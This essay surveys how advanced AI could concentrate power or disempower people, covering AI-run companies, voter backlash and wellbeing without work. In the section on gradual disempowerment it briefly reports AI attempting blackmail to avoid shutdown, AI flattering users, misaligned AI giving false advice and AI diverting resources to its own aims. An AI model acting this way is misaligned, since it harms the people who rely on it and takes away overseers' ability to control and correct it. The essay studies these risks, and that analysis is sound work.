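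If a ruler needs only a few people's cooperation, only those few can stop him. Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and going to the press. Someone almost certainly will. If the plan needs only ten people, the chance that anyone does is about 10%. In reality, people influence one another, so refusals tend to come in waves or not at all. A ruler can also choose ten accomplices more carefully than a thousand.

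Officials would lose the power to refuse orders before soldiers did. AI that did only cognitive work could replace the clerks who process arrest warrants and the analysts who draw up lists of suspects, but people would still have to make the arrests. The police and the army would then hold a larger share of the power to refuse. In a country where the army is the elite, this would do little to protect everyone else.

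An AI system could in principle refuse an unlawful order too, and it might do so more consistently than a frightened conscript. But a ruler might be able to retrain or replace it, and outsiders would need some way to check whether it would refuse.

### Votes

A person's vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs their work, and AI doesn't directly change this. But AI may make it easier for wealthy people to influence how others vote and what politicians do in office, especially if AI systems become better than human campaigners at persuading voters.

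Bell and Korinek describe a loop in which inequality and weak democracy reinforce each other. High inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more influence and encouraging corruption, populism and public discontent. Weaker democracies do less to reduce inequality, which allows it to grow further. They think a sudden shock, such as AI displacing large numbers of workers, could speed this up and leave a country with much wider income gaps and ordinary people with less political influence.

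Some evidence supports the first half of the loop, in which inequality weakens democracy. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article in the American Federation of Teachers' magazine, reports an analysis of international data in which income inequality was a highly robust predictor of where democracies erode in this century. This correlation can't show how much of the decline inequality itself causes, since weak courts and corrupt officials could cause both.

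Money would be the most direct route from inequality to political influence. The 2024 US federal elections cost roughly $15 billion, or about 0.05% of the country's annual output. A small group of owners who received half of national income could pay for an entire election on that scale with a thousandth of their annual income. Jackson and Woolley (2025) warn in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* that concentrated wealth and power could preserve only the façade of democracy. For example, voters might still choose between two candidates, both of whom had needed the same donors to get on the ballot.

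AI companies already have strong reasons to seek influence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) links the huge cost of computing for AI to a growing interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to regulate it. In August 2025, a campaign group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law.

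Elections also work only if losing leaders leave office. Supporters of defeated presidents stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 and government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. In both countries the armed forces declined to keep the loser in power. A president who had replaced soldiers and officials with machines built to obey him would not need to persuade people in those roles to keep him in office. Automating the state could therefore weaken the vote even if electoral law stayed the same.

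### Will voters act in time?

The political scientist Andrew Hall expects voters to react strongly if AI takes many jobs. His May 2026 essay, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, describes an economy that grows quickly while people lose their work. In an ordinary recession the rich suffer too, and Hall thinks this helped make the New Deal possible. In a jobless boom, voters would be furious at being shut out, and they "may well stop the boom from arriving at all". He expects demands for bans on AI in particular industries, a right for workers to veto automation, and much heavier taxes than AI companies have proposed.

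Hall found little sign of this so far. In a Fox News poll in April 2026, Americans named in their own words the issue that mattered most to them. Fox put only 1% of the answers in its "other" category, so he concludes that at most 1% named AI. In January, the polling firm Blue Rose had found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but still wasn't among the top 20. An open question may miss some concern about AI, since someone afraid of losing their job to it could answer "jobs" or "the economy". Both polls predate September, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

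Other surveys give mixed answers. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, many people fear that AI will take their job, yet a majority seem optimistic about its overall effect, and answers vary by age group and question framing. Hall finds that voters in both parties support regulating AI in general, but that Democrats favor economic intervention much more than Republicans do on more specific questions. State legislators have mostly proposed modest measures. Democrats' bills tend to restrict worker monitoring and automated hiring and firing, while Republicans' bills tend to call for data collection and retraining plans.

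Hall predicts that a real backlash will begin when unemployment rises by two percentage points and people have a clear reason to blame AI. He admits that the number is a guess, based on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. At that rate, two points would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. These estimates come from periods when jobs and growth mostly rose and fell together, which they would not do in a jobless boom. But Hall also cites research showing that people judge the economy partly by how their friends, neighbours and others like them are doing, so anger could spread far beyond those who lose work.

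Unemployment could be a poor warning sign because it counts only people who are looking for a job. The payroll data suggest that firms have been hiring fewer beginners, and some of those not hired may stay at university or stop looking. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly, but they expected a much larger fall over time in the share of adults who work or want to. Millions of people could therefore leave the workforce without setting off Hall's trigger.

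AI companies have proposed help in advance, including public wealth funds and new taxes on AI. Hall doubts that such offers can settle anything because, he argues, people usually win social contracts by fighting for them. He argues that the New Deal owed much to sit-down strikes and the fear of something more radical. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument also suggests that a company that makes a promise while it fears voters may break that promise once it no longer fears them.

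Hall suggests passing laws that take effect automatically, such as one that makes AI companies share their profits once measured job losses reach a certain level. This would let voters act now without committing the country to policies it may never need, and with less risk of acting on a wrong forecast. Hall takes that risk seriously because experts in the 1960s were sure that overpopulation would become the defining issue of their time. But a legislature can repeal such a law before it takes effect. The law would hold only if people still had enough leverage when unemployment rose, or if they had already received something harder to take back, such as shares in their own names.

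Voters have the best chance of acting in time if office jobs go first. They would then get angry while nurses, electricians, police officers and soldiers were still human, and a rise in unemployment of two percentage points would leave most of that leverage intact. The danger is greater if a government automates its forces early. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1% of the American workforce. Replacing them all with machines would raise unemployment by less than one percentage point, well short of the level at which Hall expects voters to revolt.

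## Whether the people in charge would keep control of the AI

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines no longer has to fear a mutiny, but he still needs the machines to obey him. The owners of AI likewise need to keep receiving the income it produces. If the machines stopped obeying or the income stopped arriving, the people at the top could also lose power, though later than everyone else.

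*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup, a machine revolt or a sudden leap in what AI can do. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more but is easy to overlook, because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

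In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers as pay. People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have wages to spend. If AI did the work, businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. AI would also choose more of each business's investments and suppliers, so human tastes would have less influence inside businesses too.

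States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them in all three roles. Parliament would still vote on laws, but politicians might ask AI what to enact, how to word it and what the law already says, until nobody could follow the law without AI's help.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. This never prevented cults or genocide, but it limited how long the worst ideas could last. AI can write, spread and even read material by itself, so an idea could thrive even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other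 companies' models would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

Trouble in one of these areas can spread to the others. Governments can regulate companies, but companies can lobby governments and advertise to the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while most economic activity comes to serve AI operations they don't direct. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

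### How a company hands over its decisions

Imagine a wholesaler that buys machine parts and sells them to factories. An AI suggests each order and a manager checks it. A good order earns $100 and a bad one loses $100. The AI alone gets 95% of orders right, and the manager raises this to 97%, but her time costs $10 an order. The average profit per order is

$$\text{unchecked: } 95 - 5 = \$90 \qquad \text{checked: } 97 - 3 - 10 = \$84$$

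The manager improves the orders but makes the company poorer. A rival that stops checking can use the $6 it saves to cut its prices, and the wholesaler then has to stop checking too. If the AI improves to 99%, even a manager who caught every mistake would add only $2 and still cost $10, so better AI makes supervision harder to justify.

Next, the wholesaler starts to prefer suppliers whose own AI can quote a price within a second, which pushes suppliers to automate. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whose scenario Kulveit and colleagues quote, call the result a "production web", in which automated companies deal mainly with one another and no longer need human workers or customers. Meanwhile, the wholesaler's experienced buyers retire and it trains nobody to replace them. After some years, the directors can judge the AI's decisions only by reading reports that the AI writes. They could still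 vote to switch it off, but they would lose their customers while they relearned how to run the business. The directors' loss of control also begins to weaken the state's. If the legislature proposes that a person must approve large orders, the company lobbies against the law because its foreign rivals wouldn't have to comply.

The people in charge could start to lose control well before AI works alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably have to compete first with teams of humans and AI, and those teams might win even if their work reflected human values less well.

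People can delegate a decision and still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people lose both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. By that test, the directors lose control when they can no longer realistically take the decisions back, which may be years after the AI places its first order.

The pressure to delegate also depends on how much damage mistakes do. If a bad order lost $1,000 instead of $100, checking would raise the average profit from $45 to $57, and the manager would keep her job. Competition should therefore push people out of frequent, low-stakes decisions long before rare and dangerous ones. Military decisions may be an exception, because waiting for a person could be the most harmful mistake.

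### Davidson's case for rule by a few

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may stop making most decisions, but argues that this doesn't force owners to give up their profits. The wholesaler's owner can tell the AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still collect the dividends. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI does earn wages, competition between easily copied systems should push those wages down to little more than the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left.

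Owners would also remain the main customers for culture, even if AI produced nearly all of it. Davidson expects that people harmed by AI content will do visibly badly, and that others will copy those who flourish.

He finds it hardest to believe that the most powerful people would lose control. A few governments and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. If these people had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement to slow down. Since the process is gradual, they would have time to respond.

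All this assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning it pursues its users' aims. If it is misaligned, owners could lose the income and leaders could get false advice. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch, by contrast, gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in human extinction, though neither figure comes from data.

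Davidson also tries to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. They sell AI that flatters users, because users prefer it to AI that warns them. Countries can't agree to slow down because each would have to let a foreign AI inspect its own AI's training, and none trusts the inspector. People keep using AI that gives them a little of what they want and diverts more than 99% of the resources to its own aims, because anyone who refuses falls behind. Davidson finds this case more convincing than he expected, but still thinks power would probably be concentrated enough for leaders to coordinate.

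It may not be safe to assume that AI will be aligned. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects that making AI safe will make it perform much worse, so competition could keep companies from doing it even if they knew how. Today's AI does not always obey, and in some experiments it has tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

### Obedient to whom?

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replies that AI can be aligned in the usual sense, doing what its developers want and approve, and still leave no human in charge. A government's AI could serve the state as an institution, with officials merely signing what it prepared. Or it could serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist that. He compares the first case to Britain, where His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's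 name but the king has almost no say over them.

Another commenter pointed out that English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. The comparison supports Kulveit's claim that a title can remain after the power attached to it is gone, but it doesn't show that rulers would give up that power without resisting.

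One of Kulveit's co-authors has a better explanation of why leaders wouldn't stop the process. They might understand exactly what was happening and accept it in return for being rich and powerful for the next hundred years. Each leader who took that bargain would gain an advantage, which would put pressure on the others to take it too. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to split the gains. This explanation only works if leaders care little about the distant future, and Davidson thinks people who expect AI to give them very long lives will care more.

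Kulveit also disputes that rich customers will control culture. He argues that culture shapes what customers want. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI that produced culture. But owners who compete for attention may let it produce whatever gets the most attention, as many publishers already do when they run clickbait.

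Kulveit calls it a "shell game" when people respond to each worry about AI by expecting another part of society to solve the problem. If they hear that AI may take away people's income, they say the state will redistribute it. If they hear that the state may lose interest in its citizens, they say democratic values will restrain it. If they hear that those values might change, they suggest a new law or an economic fix. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them rely on institutions that would need people less. Redistribution could even make matters worse, because the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens while they lost their leverage over the state.

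Davidson asks why three healthy systems wouldn't keep one another healthy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further, arguing that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people may mobilise against AI, or fight over it, merely because they expect it to arrive. Hall's predicted backlash against job losses would be one example. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though protest will work best while people still have jobs and can strike.

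### What economic models take for granted

Kulveit's *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, objects that most economists assume owners' property is safe and AI is part of that property. From these assumptions, it follows almost automatically that a few people will stay on top. But ownership is often a database entry, and it is worth something only if a state is able and willing to enforce it. Economists also treat AI as capital, like a tractor, but a tractor doesn't make decisions, learn new jobs or copy itself. If AI had its own aims and could own things, it could also become a consumer, and output might grow without any of the increase reaching people.

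Kulveit cites Trammell and Patel's essay as an example, and thezvi made much the same objection to it. The criticism also applies to the 100-worker economy, where the AI's owners collected its income and nothing could stop them.

He illustrates the danger with ten assumptions that each have a 60% chance of being right. All ten then hold in only 0.6% of cases:

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

This exaggerates the problem if the assumptions tend to be true or false together. A country whose courts protect shareholders is also more likely to be able to regulate AI companies. If all ten were always true or false together, the chance that they all hold would still be 60%. But Kulveit is right that you can't use a model that assumes secure property to show that property will be secure.

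In his most useful example, a philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI in charge because it is more reliable than human trustees, and lets it keep and reinvest everything it earns. The philanthropist may later change his mind, but he no longer has any say. The AI does exactly what he asked, yet none of the income reaches a human being.

### If AI could run companies or own property

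Company law makes such arrangements difficult. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software can govern.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the company, so the victims would know whom to sue if a swarm of AI agents caused harm. The scholars would eventually require AI agents that act in public to work through A-corps.

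Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI directly. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so the threat of a fine would give it a reason to obey the law. But an owner who took all the company's money out as dividends would leave the AI with little to lose. In a footnote, they suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals.

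Even a small salary could eventually make AI richer than humans if the AI saved it. Suppose all wealth earns 10% a year, and human owners spend 4% of theirs and pay AI another 1%. Human wealth then grows by 5% a year. If AI spends nothing, its wealth overtakes human wealth after about 39 years. If the state takes half of everything AI earns and spends the money on people, overtaking takes about 210 years. If competition pushes AI's salary down to its running costs, as Davidson expects, AI saves nothing and never catches up.

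Arbel and colleagues respond to fears of gradual disempowerment by saying that governments could tax A-corps, license them or ban them from critical sectors, and that people would still have the vote. This is a good answer if the state remains responsive, but Kulveit warns about this kind of rescue. With A-corps, governments could at least see how much AI controlled. Without them, an AI could still act through someone willing to lend it a name and a bank account.

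The rule that humans must own A-corps therefore matters more than whether AI may manage them. Davidson would also want a human to own any AI-run company unless there was strong evidence that the AI was aligned. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets, but expect such limits only to delay the problem, because countries that adopted them would give up economic benefits and could fall behind countries that didn't.

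### Rule by a few or by nobody

The disagreement comes down to whom AI obeys and whether people can still take decisions back.

| Assumptions | Who has power | What it means for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys its owners and elected leaders, and courts protect property | A few owners and officials | They depend on the few, but know whom to petition or oppose |
| AI obeys one ruler personally | That ruler | They have one person to persuade, and little protection if he refuses |
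| AI serves institutions, and their leaders can't change its instructions | Nobody, although leaders keep their titles | Payments and services may continue, but nobody can easily correct them |
| AI has aims of its own, and rivals can't afford to stop using it | AI systems, with no single one in charge | They may lose land, energy and other necessities |

Davidson's conclusion seems more likely if AI reliably obeys particular people, because those people would have both a reason and the means to keep their power. The case for rule by nobody is much stronger if AI is somewhat misaligned, or if it serves organisations whose leaders have forgotten how to run them.

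If a few people rule, they still have human needs. Even a selfish oligarch wants breathable air, and he may care about his relatives or reputation. Trammell and Ho's argument that rich people can keep one another paying taxes also depends on rich people still being able to decide to pay. If nobody is in charge, an automated pension office might keep sending the right amount every month for decades. But if food prices doubled, pensioners would have to find someone with the power to change the payment, and even the minister might not have it.

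## Wellbeing when paid work is no longer needed

If the pension office did keep up with food prices and paid everyone, whatever their age, people would have enough to live on but no job to go to. But *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a US poll in which 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

Millions of people already live without ordinary jobs. Chan and colleagues reviewed research on several such groups, including the unemployed, lottery winners, retirees and citizens of the Gulf states. All four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which is developing this kind of AI, though they write in their own names. They conclude that people can live well without paid work, and that much depends on whether they chose to stop working. They also conclude that a universal basic income alone would be far from enough. Their case for this is weaker,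 because they left out studies of basic income, partly on the grounds that most people in those studies still work and need to.

### What a job provides besides pay

The textile factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village with no other large employer, closed during the Great Depression. The psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the villagers and found that they borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read.

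Jahoda later argued that people take jobs for the money but also get five other things from them, which psychologists call the latent benefits of work. The table follows the definitions in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*. The last column gives the results of Creed and Macintyre's survey of unemployed Australians, as Chan and colleagues report them.

| What a job provides | Example | Did going without it predict lower wellbeing? |
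|---|---|---|
| Pay | Being able to cover next month's rent | Yes, more strongly than anything else |
| Time structure | A reason to get up at seven, and weekends that differ from the week | Yes |
| Status and identity | An answer when a stranger asks what you do | Yes |
| Shared purpose | Helping to run a hospital or build a bridge | Yes |
| Social contact | Regular dealings with people outside the family | No |
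| Regular activity | Having to do something, whether or not you feel like it | No |

According to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, a meta-analysis of research on Jahoda's theory, she thought that unemployed people miss a timetable because kindergarten, school and work impose a rhythm on them from early childhood, so they never learn to make one for themselves. If she was right, children who grew up without expecting a job might learn to fill a week on their own, and today's unemployed would be a poor guide to how those children would feel as adults.

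The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that the loss of income causes most of the harm. Someone who can't pay the rent can't plan ahead, and so loses control over her life even if she keeps to a strict timetable. If Fryer is right, generous enough payments would undo most of the damage, but on Jahoda's view people would also need something to do.

The Australian survey supports both. A study of unemployed men in Brighton, described in *Which theory is best?*, also partly supports them. It found that men with more access to Jahoda's five benefits had much better psychological wellbeing. But surveys like these can't show which came first. A lack of structure in a man's days may be a cause of his depression or a result of it.

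European surveys in the review suggest that unemployed people see friends and family about as much as anyone else does, which is surprising because people often say they would miss their colleagues. Unemployed people go less to clubs and on outings that cost money, but this seems to result more from poverty than from losing a workplace.

### Unhappy lives and pleasant days

Unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2023) pooled 46 samples from 29 studies that followed people in rich countries over time. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues report that mental health and life satisfaction fall after people lose their jobs, and that the harm grows the longer they stay unemployed.

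Daily mood is a different matter. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 714 people in Berlin and Magdeburg, about half of them in full-time work and half long-term unemployed. Each person listed everything they had done the previous day and rated how they had felt while doing it. The researchers subtracted the average rating for bad feelings from the average for good ones, and then weighted each activity by the time it took:

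$$\text{mood over the day} = \sum_j h_j A_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the share of waking time spent on activity $j$, and $A_j$ is the person's mood during it.

The employed rated their satisfaction with life at 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed at 4.6. Yet the two groups' average mood over the day was almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.24. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during nearly every activity they had in common, including eating and watching television. If the employed had spent their days as usual but felt like the unemployed whenever they weren't working, their mood score would have fallen to 3.78. The unemployed made up for this by having more time for other activities, since the employed enjoyed work less than almost anything else they did. The unemployed spent nearly twice as long with friends, for example. On Sundays, when most employed people were also at home, the employed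 felt better.

The comparison has weaknesses. The unemployed households lived on €888 a month and the employed ones on €2,974, so money must explain part of the gap in life satisfaction. The employed were also much more likely to have a degree, and most of the people the researchers approached did not take part. But Hoang and Knabe found an even stronger result for mood in British time-use data, where unemployed people enjoyed their day more, on average, than people with jobs.

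In a society without jobs, many people might therefore enjoy most of their days but think poorly of their lives. Knabe and colleagues suggest that unemployed people get used to their new routine but still believe that a good life includes a job. If so, they rate their lives poorly because they fall short of their own standard, and that standard could change if hardly anyone had a job.

Job loss can also damage people's health, which is harder to attribute to the standard they use. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used Danish records to follow 33,070 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002 and compare them with similar men whose workplaces had not closed. When a whole plant closes, the sick and the healthy lose their jobs together, so poor health is unlikely to explain who became unemployed.

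The men's risk of death was 84% higher than the comparison group's in the year of the closure, 17% higher over the first ten years and 10% higher over 20 years. They died more often from suicide, alcohol-related disease, traffic accidents and circulatory disease, but not from cancer. Chan and colleagues, who cite the later journal version, give 79% for the first year and 11% for "20 years later". The 2011 paper's 10% figure covers all 20 years, including the first, and the excess in the second decade alone was probably only a few per cent.

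Few men of working age die in any given year, so these percentages represent fairly small numbers of deaths. In Finland, VATT's *Study*, from a national economic research institute, estimates that for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 27 extra deaths within five years and 115 within 20 years, including deaths among their partners. That would still be a great many people if AI displaces millions. The Danish sample included only men with unusually steady careers, and losing a job seems to affect men's mental health more than women's.

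Denmark has a generous welfare state, so benefits don't prevent all of the harm, but they do seem to prevent some. In one study in the review, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, although the two groups differ in their attitudes to work as well as their benefits. In US states that pay higher unemployment benefits, suicide rates rise less when unemployment rises.

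*Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* finds that people's mental health tends to improve when they find another job, but rates the certainty of this evidence as low. Studies disagree about whether they recover fully. A recent American study found no lasting harm from unemployment, while a German one using the same methods found harm that persisted for at least five years after people went back to work.

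### People who stop by choice

The unemployed are, almost by definition, looking for work, so they tell us most about people who want a job and can't get one. Lottery winners can choose to stop working, but in Swedish and American studies, 85% to 89% of them carried on. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American studies.

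This is weaker evidence that people love work than it first appears. A 30-year-old who spent 4% of a $400,000 prize each year would have $16,000 to live on, so most of the Swedes couldn't afford to retire. In the American study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Since the average for all winners was $7.2 million, those who left must have won something like $20 million on average. People do seem to stop working if the prize is big enough. Many Swedish winners also used their prize to work less without quitting, by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave or cutting their hours. And lottery winners go back to jobs that still need doing, among colleagues who still have to work.

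Retirees have stopped paid work altogether, and in large American surveys over 90% of them are satisfied with their lives. When the psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement, he found little change in wellbeing for about 70% of them. For another 25%, wellbeing fell and then recovered. For the remaining 5% it improved, often because they had left a job that made them miserable. He found no group that became permanently less happy. However, his samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so he may have missed some of the sickest.

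Retirement also has drawbacks. People's memory and other mental abilities tend to decline when they retire early. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis showed this by comparing countries with different retirement rules, which makes it unlikely that people retired just because their minds were already failing. On average, retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose, although people leaving poorly paid or exhausting jobs often gain some.

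About 20% to 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for example by an employer or an illness. They have worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even when researchers allow for differences in earlier health, income and type of job. Similarly, in one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than any other group, including those who wanted to stay at home but worked because they needed the money.

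Chan and colleagues infer from this that choice matters more than work itself. They may well be right, but people who retire by choice are also those who expect to enjoy it, and no statistical adjustment can fully remove that difference. Their conclusion also raises a problem, because AI could take away that choice. If AI can do a woman's job for less than the cost of her food, she can't choose to keep that job, however generous her income. At best she could choose when to leave and what to do next.

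Some activities seem to help people after they retire. Volunteers report more purpose and better health, and the benefits appear at about one hour a week and hardly grow beyond two. Older people with hobbies tend to have better mental health, as do those who occasionally look after grandchildren, though raising grandchildren full-time often wears people out. Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering itself probably accounts for only part of the difference. Still, people may need far fewer hours of structured activity than a full-time job provides to get most of the benefits of work that Jahoda described.

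### Jobs that the state provides

A government could also keep people in jobs that the market no longer offers. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees report being happier and more satisfied with life than private-sector employees. Many young Gulf citizens would rather wait, unemployed, for a government job than take a private one.

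These posts have traditionally been secure and well paid, with light duties, so it is hard to tell whether their holders are content because they have work or because they have little of it. A comparison with citizens who received the same money and no job would help, but Chan and colleagues cite none. Even setting aside the dependence on rulers that these jobs create, their popularity is better evidence for the appeal of good conditions than for the value of working.

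Evidence from the United States shows cause and effect more clearly but comes from a very different situation. During the Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men to plant trees and look after parks and forests. The economist Anna Aizer and her colleagues found that taking part added about a year to the men's lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. But much of the programme's value may have come from preparing them for an economy that soon had plenty of jobs.

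### Giving people jobs and giving them cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of work from those of money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal employment. One group walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, working about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for eight weeks. A second group received the same pay just for answering a weekly survey, and a third received only a small fee for the survey.

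The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures into one index. Compared with the third group, the jobs raised the index by 0.21 units, while the cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. The workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, and did better in tests of memory and arithmetic. After the eight weeks, 69% of them were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77% would turn down an easier task that paid about $2.50, roughly what the average refugee had in savings at the start.

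Fryer's theory can't easily explain this, since both groups received the same money. But the trial supports only part of Jahoda's theory. The researchers found little sign that other people's company, or the job's usefulness to the community, made the workers feel better, and the workers spent the rest of their day much as the other group did. The clearest change was that they felt more valuable to their families, which is closest to the benefit Jahoda called status. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that most of the gains went to men.

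The refugees' situation was extreme. Only 11% had worked in the month before the trial, 78% showed signs of depression, and they spent about eight waking hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting idle. Work probably helps people in that position more than it would help someone with a garden, a car and friends nearby. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings. The trial also can't show how people would feel about a job after years of doing it, or whether they would value it as much if they knew a camera could do it better.

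Cash has helped more in some other trials. In the largest American one, run by OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. The trial therefore tested how extra money affects people who mostly keep working.

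A smaller German trial had better results. From 2021, it gave just over 100 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as many hours as the comparison group and reported higher life satisfaction and better mental health. It isn't clear why the American gains faded and the German ones didn't. The Americans were poorer, many had children, and their payments began during the pandemic, when other government support started and stopped.

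In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave poor rural households one-off grants worth several hundred dollars. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro found that happiness and life satisfaction rose by about a sixth of a standard deviation within months. GiveDirectly is also running a trial in which adults in some villages receive about $22 a month for 12 years, until around 2030. During the pandemic, recipients were somewhat less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed than people in villages without payments. After two years they were working as much as before, though more of them worked for themselves. Money can do a great deal for people who don't have enough to eat, but it is much harder to infer from these studies what a steady income would do for a laid-off accountant.

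Finland's trial is more relevant to her. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their basic benefit, but let them keep it whether or not they looked for work. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for people on the ordinary benefit. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, so the gap may be misleading. If it is real, dropping the requirement to look for a job made unemployment easier to bear, with hardly any extra money.

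None of these trials shows whether a UBI would leave people without status or purpose, because nearly everyone in them expected the payments to end and needed, or hoped, to work afterwards.

### When everyone else is out of work too

Some of the best evidence that unemployment hurts because of what others expect comes from people who stop being unemployed without finding a job. In Germany, unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and became pensioners. They had almost the same income and spent their days in the same way, but nobody expected them to look for work any longer, and they could call themselves retired. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the age at which they could retire early.

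Gedikli and colleagues' pooled data also show that unemployment does more harm in countries where people believe more strongly in a duty to work. In Britain, the economist Andrew Clark and his colleagues found that unemployed people felt less bad if their partner, other adults in the household or many people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. People with jobs sometimes felt worse in such regions, possibly because they feared losing their own jobs.

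This suggests that losing work would hurt less if nearly everyone lost it, but at least three findings count against that view. People in Marienthal became listless even though almost everyone there was out of work. A job still helped people in the refugee camp, where almost everyone was idle. In Denmark, the closures killed more men where local unemployment was high.

Poverty probably explains much of the misery in Marienthal and the camp. The refugees who got jobs may have benefited partly from having something their neighbours lacked, in which case giving everyone a job would have helped each of them less. The Danish men felt less shame in a region full of unemployed people, but they also had less chance of finding another job, which may have affected them more. A society that paid everyone a secure income could remove the fear of never working again, so a shared loss of work might be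 easier to bear there than in any of these places.

The transition to a world without paid work is likely to be harder than living in one. If AI replaces office workers first, former lawyers will live next door to electricians who still work, and both will have grown up believing that adults should earn their living. Chan and colleagues expect the stigma of unemployment to persist for as long as job losses are uneven. Young people could suffer the most. Researchers have found that unemployment early in life does more lasting harm, and American firms already seem to be hiring fewer beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI.

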